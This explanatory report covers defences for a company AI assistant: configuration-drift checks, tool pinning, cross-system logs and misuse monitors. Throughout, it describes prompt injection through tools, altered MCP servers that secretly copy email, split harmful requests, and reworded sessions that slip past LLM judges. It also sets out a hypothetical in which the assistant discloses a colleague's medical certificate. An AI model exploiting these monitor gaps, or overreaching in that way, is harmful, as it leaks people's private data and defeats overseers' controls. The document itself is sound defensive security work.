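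The company could also label its data more finely. A filter in front of the HR system, like the one a Chinese Wall would need, could give names a less restrictive label than leave dates. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs in a language whose rules prevent secret data from reaching untrusted output. They could still summarise classified incident reports and anonymise employee reviews by sending the contents to a trusted model. Each of these methods shifts some of the risk to the filter, the trusted model or whoever approves the release, where a mistake can still leak data.

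### What the tracking software can't see

Data can leave through channels that nobody thought to treat as sinks. An agent limited to four possible answers can still convey two bits each time, so repeated answers could gradually reveal a secret. The timing of the agent's actions could do the same. Kravchenko and colleagues limit the size and form of what a temporary copy returns, but their guarantees do not cover these hidden channels.

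Inference is a more serious problem for the company's assistant. DSCC gives combined data the highest sensitivity of its sources. This strictest-value rule assumes that joined data is never more sensitive than its most sensitive part. If the calendar is Internal and leave dates are Confidential, anything the assistant derives from them counts as Confidential, even a colleague's pregnancy, which might deserve a Restricted label.

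ChainCaps has the same gap. If a manager may see both sources, the intersection of the two sources' budgets also lets the assistant show the manager whatever it infers from them. To prevent this, the company would need to add a rule against combining those sources, so it would again have to list dangerous combinations in advance.

A proxy controls only the actions that pass through it. In some attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps, agents wrote a script and ran it later, or passed data between commands inside a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The proxy intercepted the call that started the script but not everything the script did. Jiang and colleagues suggest monitoring the operating system or the network to catch these cases.

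A tool that conceals what it does creates a similar blind spot. For example, a proxy in front of the altered Postmark server would not have detected the copies that the server secretly sent.

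## Detecting changes in an agent's configuration

DSCC, ChainCaps and similar systems enforce the labels and policies a company gives them, so they protect the company less as those labels and policies go out of date. The company can catch the changes that make its labels and policies outdated by regularly comparing its agent's current settings with the ones it approved.

### The detection loop

The comparison takes five steps:

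1. Record a baseline. The company stores the approved settings in a form that a program can read, along with who approved them and why.
2. Read the configuration in force. A program collects the current settings from the systems that enforce them. For the assistant, it queries the mail system for the permitted recipients, because the assistant's own settings file may be out of date.
3. Compare the two and list the differences.
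4. Judge each difference. Somebody finds out who made the change, whether they had permission, and what the agent can now do.
5. Restore the old setting or approve the new one. An approved setting becomes part of the baseline, so the next comparison won't report it again.

A company that checks an agent's configuration every n days finds a change an average of n/2 days after it happens. A nightly comparison would have found the assistant's new email rule the next morning. The mail administrators could then have explained the office move, and the company could have approved outside email for three weeks.

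### What an agent's baseline contains

A baseline for an ordinary server lists its software and settings. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) argues that an agent also needs a record of what it may do. A conventional software inventory might show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether it can email outsiders without approval. The proposed record covers the agent's prompts, model, tools, memory, approval rules, credentials, owner and logs, as well as any other agents it can give work to.

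For the company's assistant, the main entries might look like this:

| Part of the baseline | What to record | A change it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full standing instructions | Someone deletes the ban on identifying people in anonymous data |
| Model | The exact version, not just the product name | IT switches to a cheaper model |
| Tools | Each tool's description, inputs, version and server address | A supplier rewrites a description |
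| Scopes | What each account or token can reach, including limits such as permitted recipients | The service account gains access to pay records |
| Approval rules | Which actions need a person's consent, and every stored approval | An employee chooses "always allow" for a sensitive action |
| Memory | What the assistant may save, for how long, and who can retrieve it | Saved facts last a year instead of a week |

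Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They then made up to three random changes to each record, such as adding a tool, removing an approval requirement or turning off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

A working program should get a perfect score on this test, because every change was an edit to a field that the program compares. The test doesn't cover changes that someone makes in the mail system but never enters in the record. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations, so the second step of the loop has to read live settings.

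Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0. Many of the agents lacked adequate logs, controls on prompt changes or hashes of their tool descriptions, so a company that adopted one would have to build much of this itself.

### Hashes and field-by-field comparison

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a company can check whether a long record of settings has changed by comparing 64 characters. The program must first put the record in a standard form, because the same settings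 in a different order would otherwise give a different hash.

The table shows three versions of a small record for the assistant, with invented hashes.

| | January | After a spelling correction | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Help staff arange meetings" | "Help staff arrange meetings" | "Help staff arrange meetings" |
| Email recipients | Colleagues | Colleagues | Any address |
| Start of hash | 3fa9 | c81e | 07b2 |

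Correcting a spelling mistake and letting the assistant write to strangers both change the configuration's hash, but the hash doesn't show what changed. Only a field-by-field comparison does, and it requires the full earlier record because nobody can recover the settings from a hash.

A hash also covers only what the record includes. If the record listed the tool as "send email" without its permitted recipients, the June hash would match the previous one.

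KYA ("Know Your Agents"), an open-source package from Veldt Labs, uses both methods. According to *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), the program hashes the fields that affect policy and ignores counters and timestamps, which change in normal use. If the new hash differs from the approved one, KYA retrieves the approved version, lists the fields that changed and alerts a reviewer. It never overwrites its history. Restoring an old version creates a new entry, and each entry records both when the change reportedly happened and when the database stored it. A long gap between the two may mean someone backdated the change.

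Quadri reports 18 hashed fields but lists 19. None of them is a memory setting, so the assistant could start keeping saved facts for a year without changing the hash.

KYA also compares the human oversight an agent's settings require with the oversight that takes place, recording both each time the agent runs. In Quadri's example, an agent's settings call for a mix of human and automatic decisions, but the agent runs without a person 90% of the time. Comparing only the settings would not reveal this problem, since the agent's declared mode never changed.

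Quadri excludes three kinds of drift from the hash check: changes a provider makes to its model's behavior, changes in the data a tool returns, and changes to the documents an agent searches. KYA's main result, that it blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 hostile prompts, concerns attacks rather than configuration drift.

### Fixing tools to an approved version

Third-party tools are harder to check because their suppliers can change them at any time. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for tool definitions that clients can verify, MCP clients typically tie a user's approval to a tool's name and don't recheck the full definition before each call. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

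The usual remedy is pinning, or fixing a tool to its approved version. The client stores a hash of the tool's description and inputs. If the hash changes, the client blocks the tool until somebody approves the new definition. If the tool runs on the company's own computers, the company can also pin its code. Pinning the code would have stopped the malicious version of the Postmark server from being installed as a routine update, although a reviewer would still have had to notice that the new code secretly copied emails.

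*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often MCP servers change, using the full public registry of 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the wording or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host.

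Most of these changes were probably harmless, since developers often rewrite descriptions or switch hosting companies. However, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Only 56% of the scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were correct, though, and larger projects may both change more often and give a scanner more code to flag. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a company has to keep its own copy to tell whether a tool has changed.

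*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking mainly the servers that had changed before, to save effort, would miss too many changes on other servers. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text approved and rechecking every server at regular intervals.

A tool's behaviour can change even if its version doesn't. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks, with the versions fixed. Seven tools gave different responses from those on record, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. A hash of a tool's description can't detect this kind of change.

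ProbeID records a tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval, then later repeats a secret random selection of those calls and compares the responses. In one experiment with 32 calls per check, it wrongly accepted an altered tool in 0.6% of checks when the stored calls could trigger the difference. It always accepted two other altered tools because none of the stored calls triggered their differences. When Chen and colleagues added the checks to a working agent, tasks with corrupted data fell from 15 to 9 out of 16.

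Test calls also can't reveal side effects that don't appear in the response. The altered Postmark server could have reported a successful delivery as before while sending a copy to a stranger. Some tools are also awkward to test, since a trial call to an email tool sends a real email.

### When the inspection tools are wrong

A program that reads the current settings can fail. For example, an expired log-in might produce an empty list of permitted recipients, which looks the same as a rule that permits nobody. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in cloud infrastructure, not in agents' own settings. In its system, one agent chooses what to verify and interprets the evidence, and a second devises and runs the checks. The agents must check each property in a set number of different ways before they draw a conclusion. To find out whether a machine is reachable,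 they might ping it and send it a message.

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in cloud services. In some runs, the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance metrics returned nothing. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| System | Correct tools | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
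| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RIVA with three checks failed completely because the benchmark didn't have three ways to check the same property, so the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

Abuzakuk and colleagues emphasise that RIVA raised the average from 27.3% to 50.0% with faulty tools. This is weak evidence that RIVA compensates for faulty tools, because the single agent did about as well with faulty tools as with correct ones. RIVA even scored higher with faulty tools than with correct ones, which suggests a lot of random variation. The researchers attribute most of RIVA's gain with correct tools to dividing the work between two agents. But the same two agents gained nothing when they made only one check, so the second check probably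 mattered more.

Even the best result left almost half the tasks unsolved, so a company that can read its settings should compare them exactly instead of asking a language model to judge them. Testing what the agent can do is also useful. For the email rule, a program could read the setting and also try to send a harmless message from the assistant's account to an outside address the company controls. A similar test would have revealed the internet connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

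### Vendors' advice

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends storing the baseline configuration as versioned code, because software can't check running systems against a wiki page. AWS's own products compare running systems with that code and record who made each change. They don't always cover prompts, safety settings and tool permissions, so AWS recommends keeping these in a separate versioned store and reviewing prompt edits the same way as code changes. It also suggests regularly comparing development, testing and live systems to catch differences that build up over months.

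AWS recommends correcting some changes automatically. Automatic correction suits settings that nobody has a good reason to change, such as logging. If a program had automatically restored the assistant's email rule, it would have interrupted the office move, and the mail administrators might then have turned the program off.

In February 2026, Microsoft described ten common misconfigurations in agents built with its Copilot Studio and supplied search queries for finding them. The queries find agents that can email external mailboxes, published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, agents whose owners' accounts are disabled, and MCP tools that run with their creator's credentials. Because the queries don't compare agents with an approved baseline, they can find a dangerous setting that an organization approved by mistake. Microsoft also advises restricting email to approved domains or fixed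 recipients.

AWS and Microsoft both sell the products that their advice relies on, and neither gives figures for how many harmful changes its methods catch.

### Checking combinations after every change

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Rewriting the assistant's prompt might alter a hundred lines without adding any permission, whereas the June change altered one field and made theft possible. Each detected change should therefore trigger a recalculation of the agent's effective access and its closure, meaning everything its permissions make possible in combination.

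Spera shows that the calculation doesn't have to start over after each change. When somebody adds a rule, the program checks whether all its preconditions are already in the closure. If so, it adds the results and looks for further rules that can now fire. If not, the closure stays the same. The agent remains safe if the updated closure contains no forbidden outcome. When somebody adds a permission, the program adds it to the old closure and continues from there.

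In June, the program adds outside email to a closure that already contains private data and strangers' text. This immediately triggers the theft rule, and the check fails. The company could refuse the change, or let the assistant write to the moving firms only in separate sessions without access to HR records or to memory saved from them.

The table applies the comparison and the new calculation to all five changes, with theft by a stranger as the forbidden outcome.

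| Change | Comparison with the baseline | New closure calculation |
|---|---|---|
| February: access to pay records | Reports a wider scope | Passes, although a later leak would do more damage |
| March: room-booking tool | Reports a new tool | Passes if the tool keeps data inside the company |
| April: new model | Reports a new version | Passes, because the rules don't cover how models behave |
| May: medical certificates in leave entries | Reports nothing | Doesn't run |
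| June: email to any address | Reports different recipients | Fails, because theft is now possible |

IT would still need to repeat its behavioural tests on the new model.

A badly designed check could also miss the June change. A comparison program might show it as a deletion, because the words "colleagues only" disappear. In Spera's model, removing a permission from a safe set can't make it unsafe, so the program might be designed to ignore deletions. The company has to define how each setting translates into permissions, so that deleting a restriction counts as adding access.

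Simultaneous approvals can cause a similar mistake. Suppose an agent reads web pages but has neither HR access nor outside email. One team requests HR access for the agent while another requests outside email. Each request passes when checked against the current configuration, but together they complete the lethal trifecta. The company should repeat the calculation just before each change takes effect. It should also run the calculation when an employee changes jobs, since an agent that uses the employee's account may gain access too.

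KYA takes a looser approach. It gives each agent a risk score out of 100 and multiplies the score when the agent has certain combinations of traits. In one example, an agent that runs code and accepts users' input rises from 63 to 94, which moves it from "high" to "critical". The multipliers moved two of six example agents into a higher category. Quadri based the weights on expert judgement and published guidance, among other things, but hasn't calibrated them against real incidents. When Dutta and Moharir tried two scoring formulas on their 13 agents, the formulas gave the same risk label only 46% of the time. Scores like these may help a company decide which changes to review first, but they are too rough to replace a list of forbidden outcomes.

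### Changes that the loop misses

The main weakness of comparing settings is that it misses new data that an agent can read under an unchanged permission, like the medical certificates in May. To catch such data, the company would have to track what its data contains, for example by scanning for new kinds of documents or requiring a review whenever a team adds a field to a system that an agent can read.

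A comparison also can't detect problems that were already in the baseline. If a tool was malicious when the company approved it, a matching hash shows only that the tool hasn't changed. Calculating the closure for the baseline can reveal an unsafe combination that the company approved, but only if the rules are complete. The assistant's first set of rules, for example, left out web requests.

Reviewers who get too many alerts may start approving them by habit, as users do with permission prompts. Suppose a company has 50 agents with 20 different tools each, and each tool's description changes twice a year. It would get 2,000 alerts a year, or about eight every working day, before counting changes to prompts, models and permissions. Quadri calls human review the bottleneck and warns against the pressure to relax it. The company could reduce the load by urgently reviewing only the changes that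 make a forbidden outcome possible and leaving the rest for a weekly review. This works only if the rules and manifests are correct.

Manifests go out of date. Suppose the room-booking tool gains a feature that emails confirmations to visitors. If nobody updates its manifest, the closure calculation will still treat the tool as internal and miss a new way for HR data to leave the company.

*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* found that small risks of mistakes in writing manifests add up across many manifests. The risk of manifests going out of date adds up in the same way. If each manifest has a 1% chance of going out of date in a given month, a company with 60 sensitive sources has a 45% chance of at least one outdated manifest after one month and a 97% chance after six, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

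Jiang and colleagues propose software that drafts manifests from a tool's documentation and observed behaviour, and automatic tests that run before a company deploys a new tool. Repeating those tests whenever a tool changes would catch some outdated manifests. The company could also store a hash of the approved tool in its manifest and block the tool if its current hash differs. For the in-house booking tool, the hash could cover the code itself, so the new feature would trigger a review. For a tool on another firm's server, the company can usually see only the description, so the manifest can become wrong without the hash changing.

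## Monitoring agent activity across systems

When a hash misses a change in a tool, the company may still notice the effects in its logs, which record who did what and when in each system. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate recommended that organisations log agents' actions and outcomes, set alerts for unusual or unauthorised behaviour, and keep a way to stop an agent while it is running.

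### Joining the logs

Suppose the assistant overreaches during the office move, opening a colleague's medical certificate and telling the removal firm what it says. Four systems each record a part of this:

| System | Time | Entry | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR records | 10:02:11 | Read leave entry and attachment, employee 4127 | Assistant's service account |
| Calendar | 10:02:14 | Read team calendar | Manager |
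| Web gateway | 10:02:19 | Opened removal firm's booking page | Assistant |
| Email | 10:02:31 | Sent message to removal firm | Manager |

The HR team sees a service account that reads leave entries all day. The mail administrators see a manager writing to a firm the company has hired. Nothing connects the first log entry to the last, because the two systems recorded different accounts and the HR log doesn't show which employee was using the assistant.

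Four extra fields would connect the four entries. The first is a separate identity for each agent, which lets an investigator tell its actions from the manager's. The second is a task identifier, which the agent's program creates for each request and attaches to every call, so that the entries can be grouped. The third is the person on whose behalf the agent acted. The fourth is the classes of data the agent touched, such as "leave" or "medical", so that a reviewer can see the danger without opening the certificate.

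Ordinary software already uses open standards such as OpenTelemetry to follow a request through several programs. OpenTelemetry gives each request an identifier that every program repeats in its own records. MCP treats every request as independent, so the agent's program or a gateway has to add the identifier.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records the user's prompt, the order of the calls and the source of each argument. It removes these extra fields before a call reaches the tool, so the tool works as usual. It blocks any action that doesn't fit known legitimate runs. However, the agent itself supplies the argument sources, so a model error could put a wrong source in the record.

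### Three detectors

The simplest detector is a fixed rule that raises an alarm when an agent reads sensitive data and then contacts an outside address. It uses the order of calls within a task, the data classes and the destinations. The rule resembles taint tracking, except that it alerts someone instead of blocking the call. It would fire on the email to the removal firm even if the email gave only the date of the move, because it doesn't check what the message contains. It would miss a leak to the wrong colleague or through a channel that nobody had listed as outbound.

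A second detector compares the agent's behavior with its own past behavior. It learns from earlier tasks which tools the agent usually calls, in what order and with what kind of content. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks for calls that break the expected order and for calls that follow it but don't make sense together, as when an assistant looks up one employee and then writes about another. This can catch harm that no rule covers, but new legitimate work also looks unusual, so the first day of the office move would probably set off alarms. Gradual changes can make the detector miss real harm. After three weeks of emails to outside firms, it treats emails to strangers as normal and may miss a theft through the forgotten June rule. A comparison of settings would still report that rule, because the approved baseline doesn't change with the agent's behavior.

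The third detector keeps a running total of what each user has learned about each person through the agent. The company might give a leave entry 4 points, a pattern of absences 3 and a clinic appointment 4, and set the limit at 10. The manager whose assistant inferred a pregnancy from these three sources would reach 11. The other two detectors might not react, since no data left the company and the assistant normally reads all three sources.

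A detector that totals points for the facts an agent gathers about a person relies on someone to set the points, and it can miss an inference drawn from two facts that look harmless. It must also recognise that "Sara's Tuesday appointment" and employee 4127 concern the same person. For an anonymous survey comment, the detector could instead count the bits of identifying information the agent's searches reveal, and raise an alarm before they narrow the possible writers to one.

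### Tests on harmless-looking steps

Many recent experiments use a language model to read the record of a session and score how suspicious it looks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 such setups on about 6,200 session records. In some sessions, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result contains hidden instructions.

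The researchers also measured when each monitor raised its first alarm. A monitor got credit for timing only if that alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one session, the agent sends a phishing email, collects passwords, logs in with them and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be too late, and one at message 1 would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything wrong.

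The table gives results for monitors running on Google's Gemma 4, set so that they flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: flagged | Flagged in time | Hidden instructions: flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole session, judging the intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | Could not meet the 10% limit | – |
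| Whole session, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes extracted from the session | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Seeing the whole session helped with split requests. For hidden instructions, what the monitor judged mattered even more. A monitor that judged the intent of the tasks could not get its false alarm rate below 63%, while one that read the same material but judged the agent's actions caught nearly everything.

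Almost all the badly timed alarms on split requests were early. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, so the low timing scores don't mean that half the attacks got through. But many of these alarms flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one of the 21 the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had appeared. On most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm occurred.

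The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's timing scores for split requests by about 12 percentage points on average. Gemma also wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, so real sessions may look different. Language models marked where the harm began in the split requests, and two of them agreed on the exact message in only 27 of 40 sessions.

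### Anomalies in tool traces

Training a small statistical model on the tool calls takes less compute. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) used 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, outputs or both.

Zavrak measured the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary session. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A neural network scored 0.640 when given only the tool names, a code for the arguments and the length of each response, and 0.917 when given the text of the arguments and responses. The attacks mostly replaced a file path or changed a "true" to a "false", which left the pattern of calls unchanged.

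XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, had the best score, 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of ordinary sessions. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught only 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%. Small changes were the hardest to detect. One run of the neural network caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both inputs and outputs, but only 36.8% of those that altered just an input.

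These results may partly reflect the detector learning to recognise one language model's style, because all the attacked sessions in the main collection came from that model, while the ordinary sessions came from eight. Zavrak avoided another problem by keeping the training and test tasks separate. When training and test sessions shared the same tasks, the score without text rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because the detector had memorised which tools each task used. Results from studies that don't separate the tasks could be too high for the same reason.

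Zavrak's detector also works only after the session has ended, so it could help an investigator the next morning but could not stop the email from reaching the removal firm.

Faster detectors have to judge a session before it is complete, and often from a single odd step. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) shows that converting each step to a vector and averaging the vectors works poorly, because one abnormal step in a 20-step task supplies only a twentieth of the average. This method's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed below 0.70. Comparing the steps with the user's request raised the score to about 0.82, but this method ignored the order of the steps and performed poorly on records in a different format.

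*TrajAD* (2026) checks each step as it happens and halts the agent before the next one if something is wrong. Its training data consists of correct runs and copies in which the researchers altered a step and completed the run from there. General-purpose language models struggled to tell the correct runs from the altered ones, so the researchers trained a specialised model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a similar weakness in guard models, which developers train mainly to recognise unsafe messages and which perform poorly on whole agent runs.

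### The gap between sessions

Most of these detectors reset with each session. On Monday the manager asks about cover, and the assistant reads a colleague's leave entry and absences, worth 7 points. On Thursday, in a new session, it reads the same colleague's clinic appointment, worth 4. Neither session reaches the limit of 10, but the manager now knows everything that would have raised an alarm in a single session. Taint tracking has the same gap, because a new session has no record that the assistant opened a medical certificate in an earlier one.

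Data can also pass from one session to the next through the company's systems. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a secret that enters as a configuration setting. A later session summarises it in a weekly digest, and another attaches the digest, which is no longer marked as containing a secret, to a status update for someone outside the company.

Azarafrooz tested three ways of detecting such attacks, each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The model read one session at a time, every message from all sessions in order, or up to 50 messages that a program had selected as the most unusual. The test included 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. In a second version, another model reworded the sessions that looked suspicious on their own but kept the web addresses, file names and other details that linked them.

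| What the judge reads | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, look-alike cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first row fell so far partly by design, because the rewording continued until that judge stopped flagging the attack or six attempts had failed. The second row is more surprising because the judge still missed half the reworded attacks, even though all the messages fitted within the model's limit and included everything it needed to connect the sessions. Evidently, more data is not enough if the important messages are hard to pick out. Joining all the sessions also creates a risk, because harmless fragments from separate sessions can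 combine into a prompt injection aimed at the judge.

The test is small, so a difference like 25 versus 23 could be chance. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, a company in this field, and tested only Claude models as judges. The judge that read every message ran only once, after they had all arrived, so it could not have stopped anything in progress.

A running total that never resets would close the gap but eventually get in the way of ordinary work. Three holiday requests from the same employee add up to 12 points, so by the end of a year the manager would trigger an alarm for most of the team. Permanent taint would be worse, because the assistant could never email an outside firm again after opening its first medical certificate.

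The company could instead let old points fade, for example by halving them every 30 days. Points from holiday requests four months apart would then barely accumulate, since each request's points would have fallen to a sixteenth of their value by the next. But a manager who waited a week between the two sessions would also stay below the limit, because the first 7 points would have faded to 5.95, for a total of 9.95, even though the manager's memory doesn't fade at the same rate. A half-life is a compromise between missed cases and unnecessary alarms, and a poor measure of what someone still knows.

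Whatever the half-life, the total should follow the person who asks, as under a Chinese Wall, and include facts the assistant retrieves from memory. Facts a manager needs for the job, such as the team's names, could add nothing to the total. A reviewer could clear a total after recording a reason, for example when an HR officer is handling one employee's long illness.

### Why most alarms are false

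Suppose a company has 100 agents that each handle 50 sessions a day. In 20 working days they complete 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Even a detector that catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms along with about 10 real ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than eight hours every working day.

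The published detectors would do worse. At the 7.1% false-alarm rate of Zavrak's best detector, the company would get about 7,100 false alarms for nine real ones. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, it would get about 10,000 false alarms. Benchmarks don't reveal this problem because harm is common in them. In Zavrak's main collection, 86% of sessions were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 86% of the time. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score for this reason.

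Requiring two detectors to agree can help a great deal, as can checking only the riskiest sessions. In the table, each detector is assumed to catch 99% of the harmful sessions it examines. In the last two rows, the company checks only the 2,000 sessions in which an agent read sensitive data and then contacted an outside address. These include 9 of the 10 harmful sessions.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
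|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all sessions | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two detectors must agree, independent errors | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Two detectors must agree, 20% of the first one's false alarms recur | 9.8 | 200 | 5% |
| One detector, 2,000 risky sessions, 1% false alarms | 8.9 | 20 | 31% |
| One detector, 2,000 risky sessions, 21% false alarms | 8.9 | 427 | 2% |

The second row is too optimistic for most real detectors. An unusual but legitimate task, like the first day of an office move, would probably trigger both the sequence rule and the comparison with past behaviour. Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes, so a running total might complement the sequence rule better than a second sequence rule would.

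The fourth row has a similar weakness. Harmless sessions that involve sensitive data and outside addresses resemble harmful ones, so the detector will probably flag more than 1% of them. In Azarafrooz's test, even the best arrangement flagged 3 of the 14 look-alike cases, or 21%, the rate used in the last row. Narrowing the scope also excludes some harmful sessions. In the tenth session, for example, the assistant might tell a manager that a colleague is pregnant, which involves no outside address.

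A company can use a noisy detector more safely if its alarms have mild consequences. Holding an outgoing email until the user confirms it causes a delay of a few seconds, whereas shutting down the agent or opening an investigation into an employee is much more disruptive.

### How much companies can see

None of these detectors works on actions that the company doesn't record. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covered a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. According to El Destape's *Alarma en las empresas*, Sapio Research carried out the survey for Illumio, a security company that sells tools for restricting access between systems. The respondents came from 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio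 warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

The two answers are compatible, since a company can know that its assistant reads HR records without being able to list which ones it read on a given day. An investigator needs that detail, and about half the respondents didn't claim to have it. The survey measures what respondents believe about their systems, and nobody checked their answers against logs.

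Other surveys also found gaps in how organisations monitor agents. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, yet in the past year 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organisations in Cequence Security's research could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over 30 days. Only 32% could automatically detect and contain an action outside an agent's scope within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Fewer than half the respondents to Delinea's finance survey continuously monitored the risk from accumulated access.

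Security chiefs in a Trellix survey of 600 companies put the time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours, and the time to respond at another eight (Help Net Security, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026). These incidents include ones caused by careless and malicious employees as well as by agents. An agent can read a record and email it within 20 seconds, so a monitor that takes hours to detect an incident mostly limits repeated harm and helps with the clean-up.

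### The log as a store of sensitive data

A central log of HR, calendar, web and email activity combines the data that the company wanted to keep apart. If it stores full text, it could hold, for example, an employee's medical certificate, the email about it and a manager's question about it. An attacker who broke into the log could get this data without using the assistant, and a curious administrator could learn more from the log than from any one system.

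The log also records what employees ask. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat false alarms as an ethical problem, because they can send an innocent person's conversation to a reviewer. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, named by 46% of respondents.

Leaving out the text protects privacy but weakens detection. Zavrak accepts that a company that can't inspect content may have to rely on the version without text, which scored 0.640. Storing vectors instead of text still puts privacy at risk, because vectors can also reveal the content.

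One answer is to split the log into two parts. The first holds the fields that link records across systems: the agent, the task, the person, the data classes and the destination. Sequence rules and running totals need little else. The second holds the encrypted text. A reviewer can open one task's text only after an alarm and with a colleague's approval. The company should log each time a reviewer opens text, and keep that record where reviewers can't change it.

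Even a log entry that lists only employee 4127 and the data class "medical" reveals that she has a medical record on file. Replacing her name with a hash would not hide her identity, because anyone with the staff list could hash all 4,096 names in a moment and find the match. The hash should use a secret key that the log's administrators don't hold.

Deleting old log entries leaves less for a thief to take, but it can also remove evidence that an investigator needs. The earliest of Anthropic's test incidents happened in April but were not discovered until July, so a log that deleted everything after 30 days would have held no trace of them. The company could delete the text after 30 days, keep the joining fields for a year, and store the running totals without the facts behind them. If a total raised an alarm after two months, the reviewer would know that someone had learned a lot about employee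 4127 and which kinds of data were involved, but could no longer read the assistant's answers.
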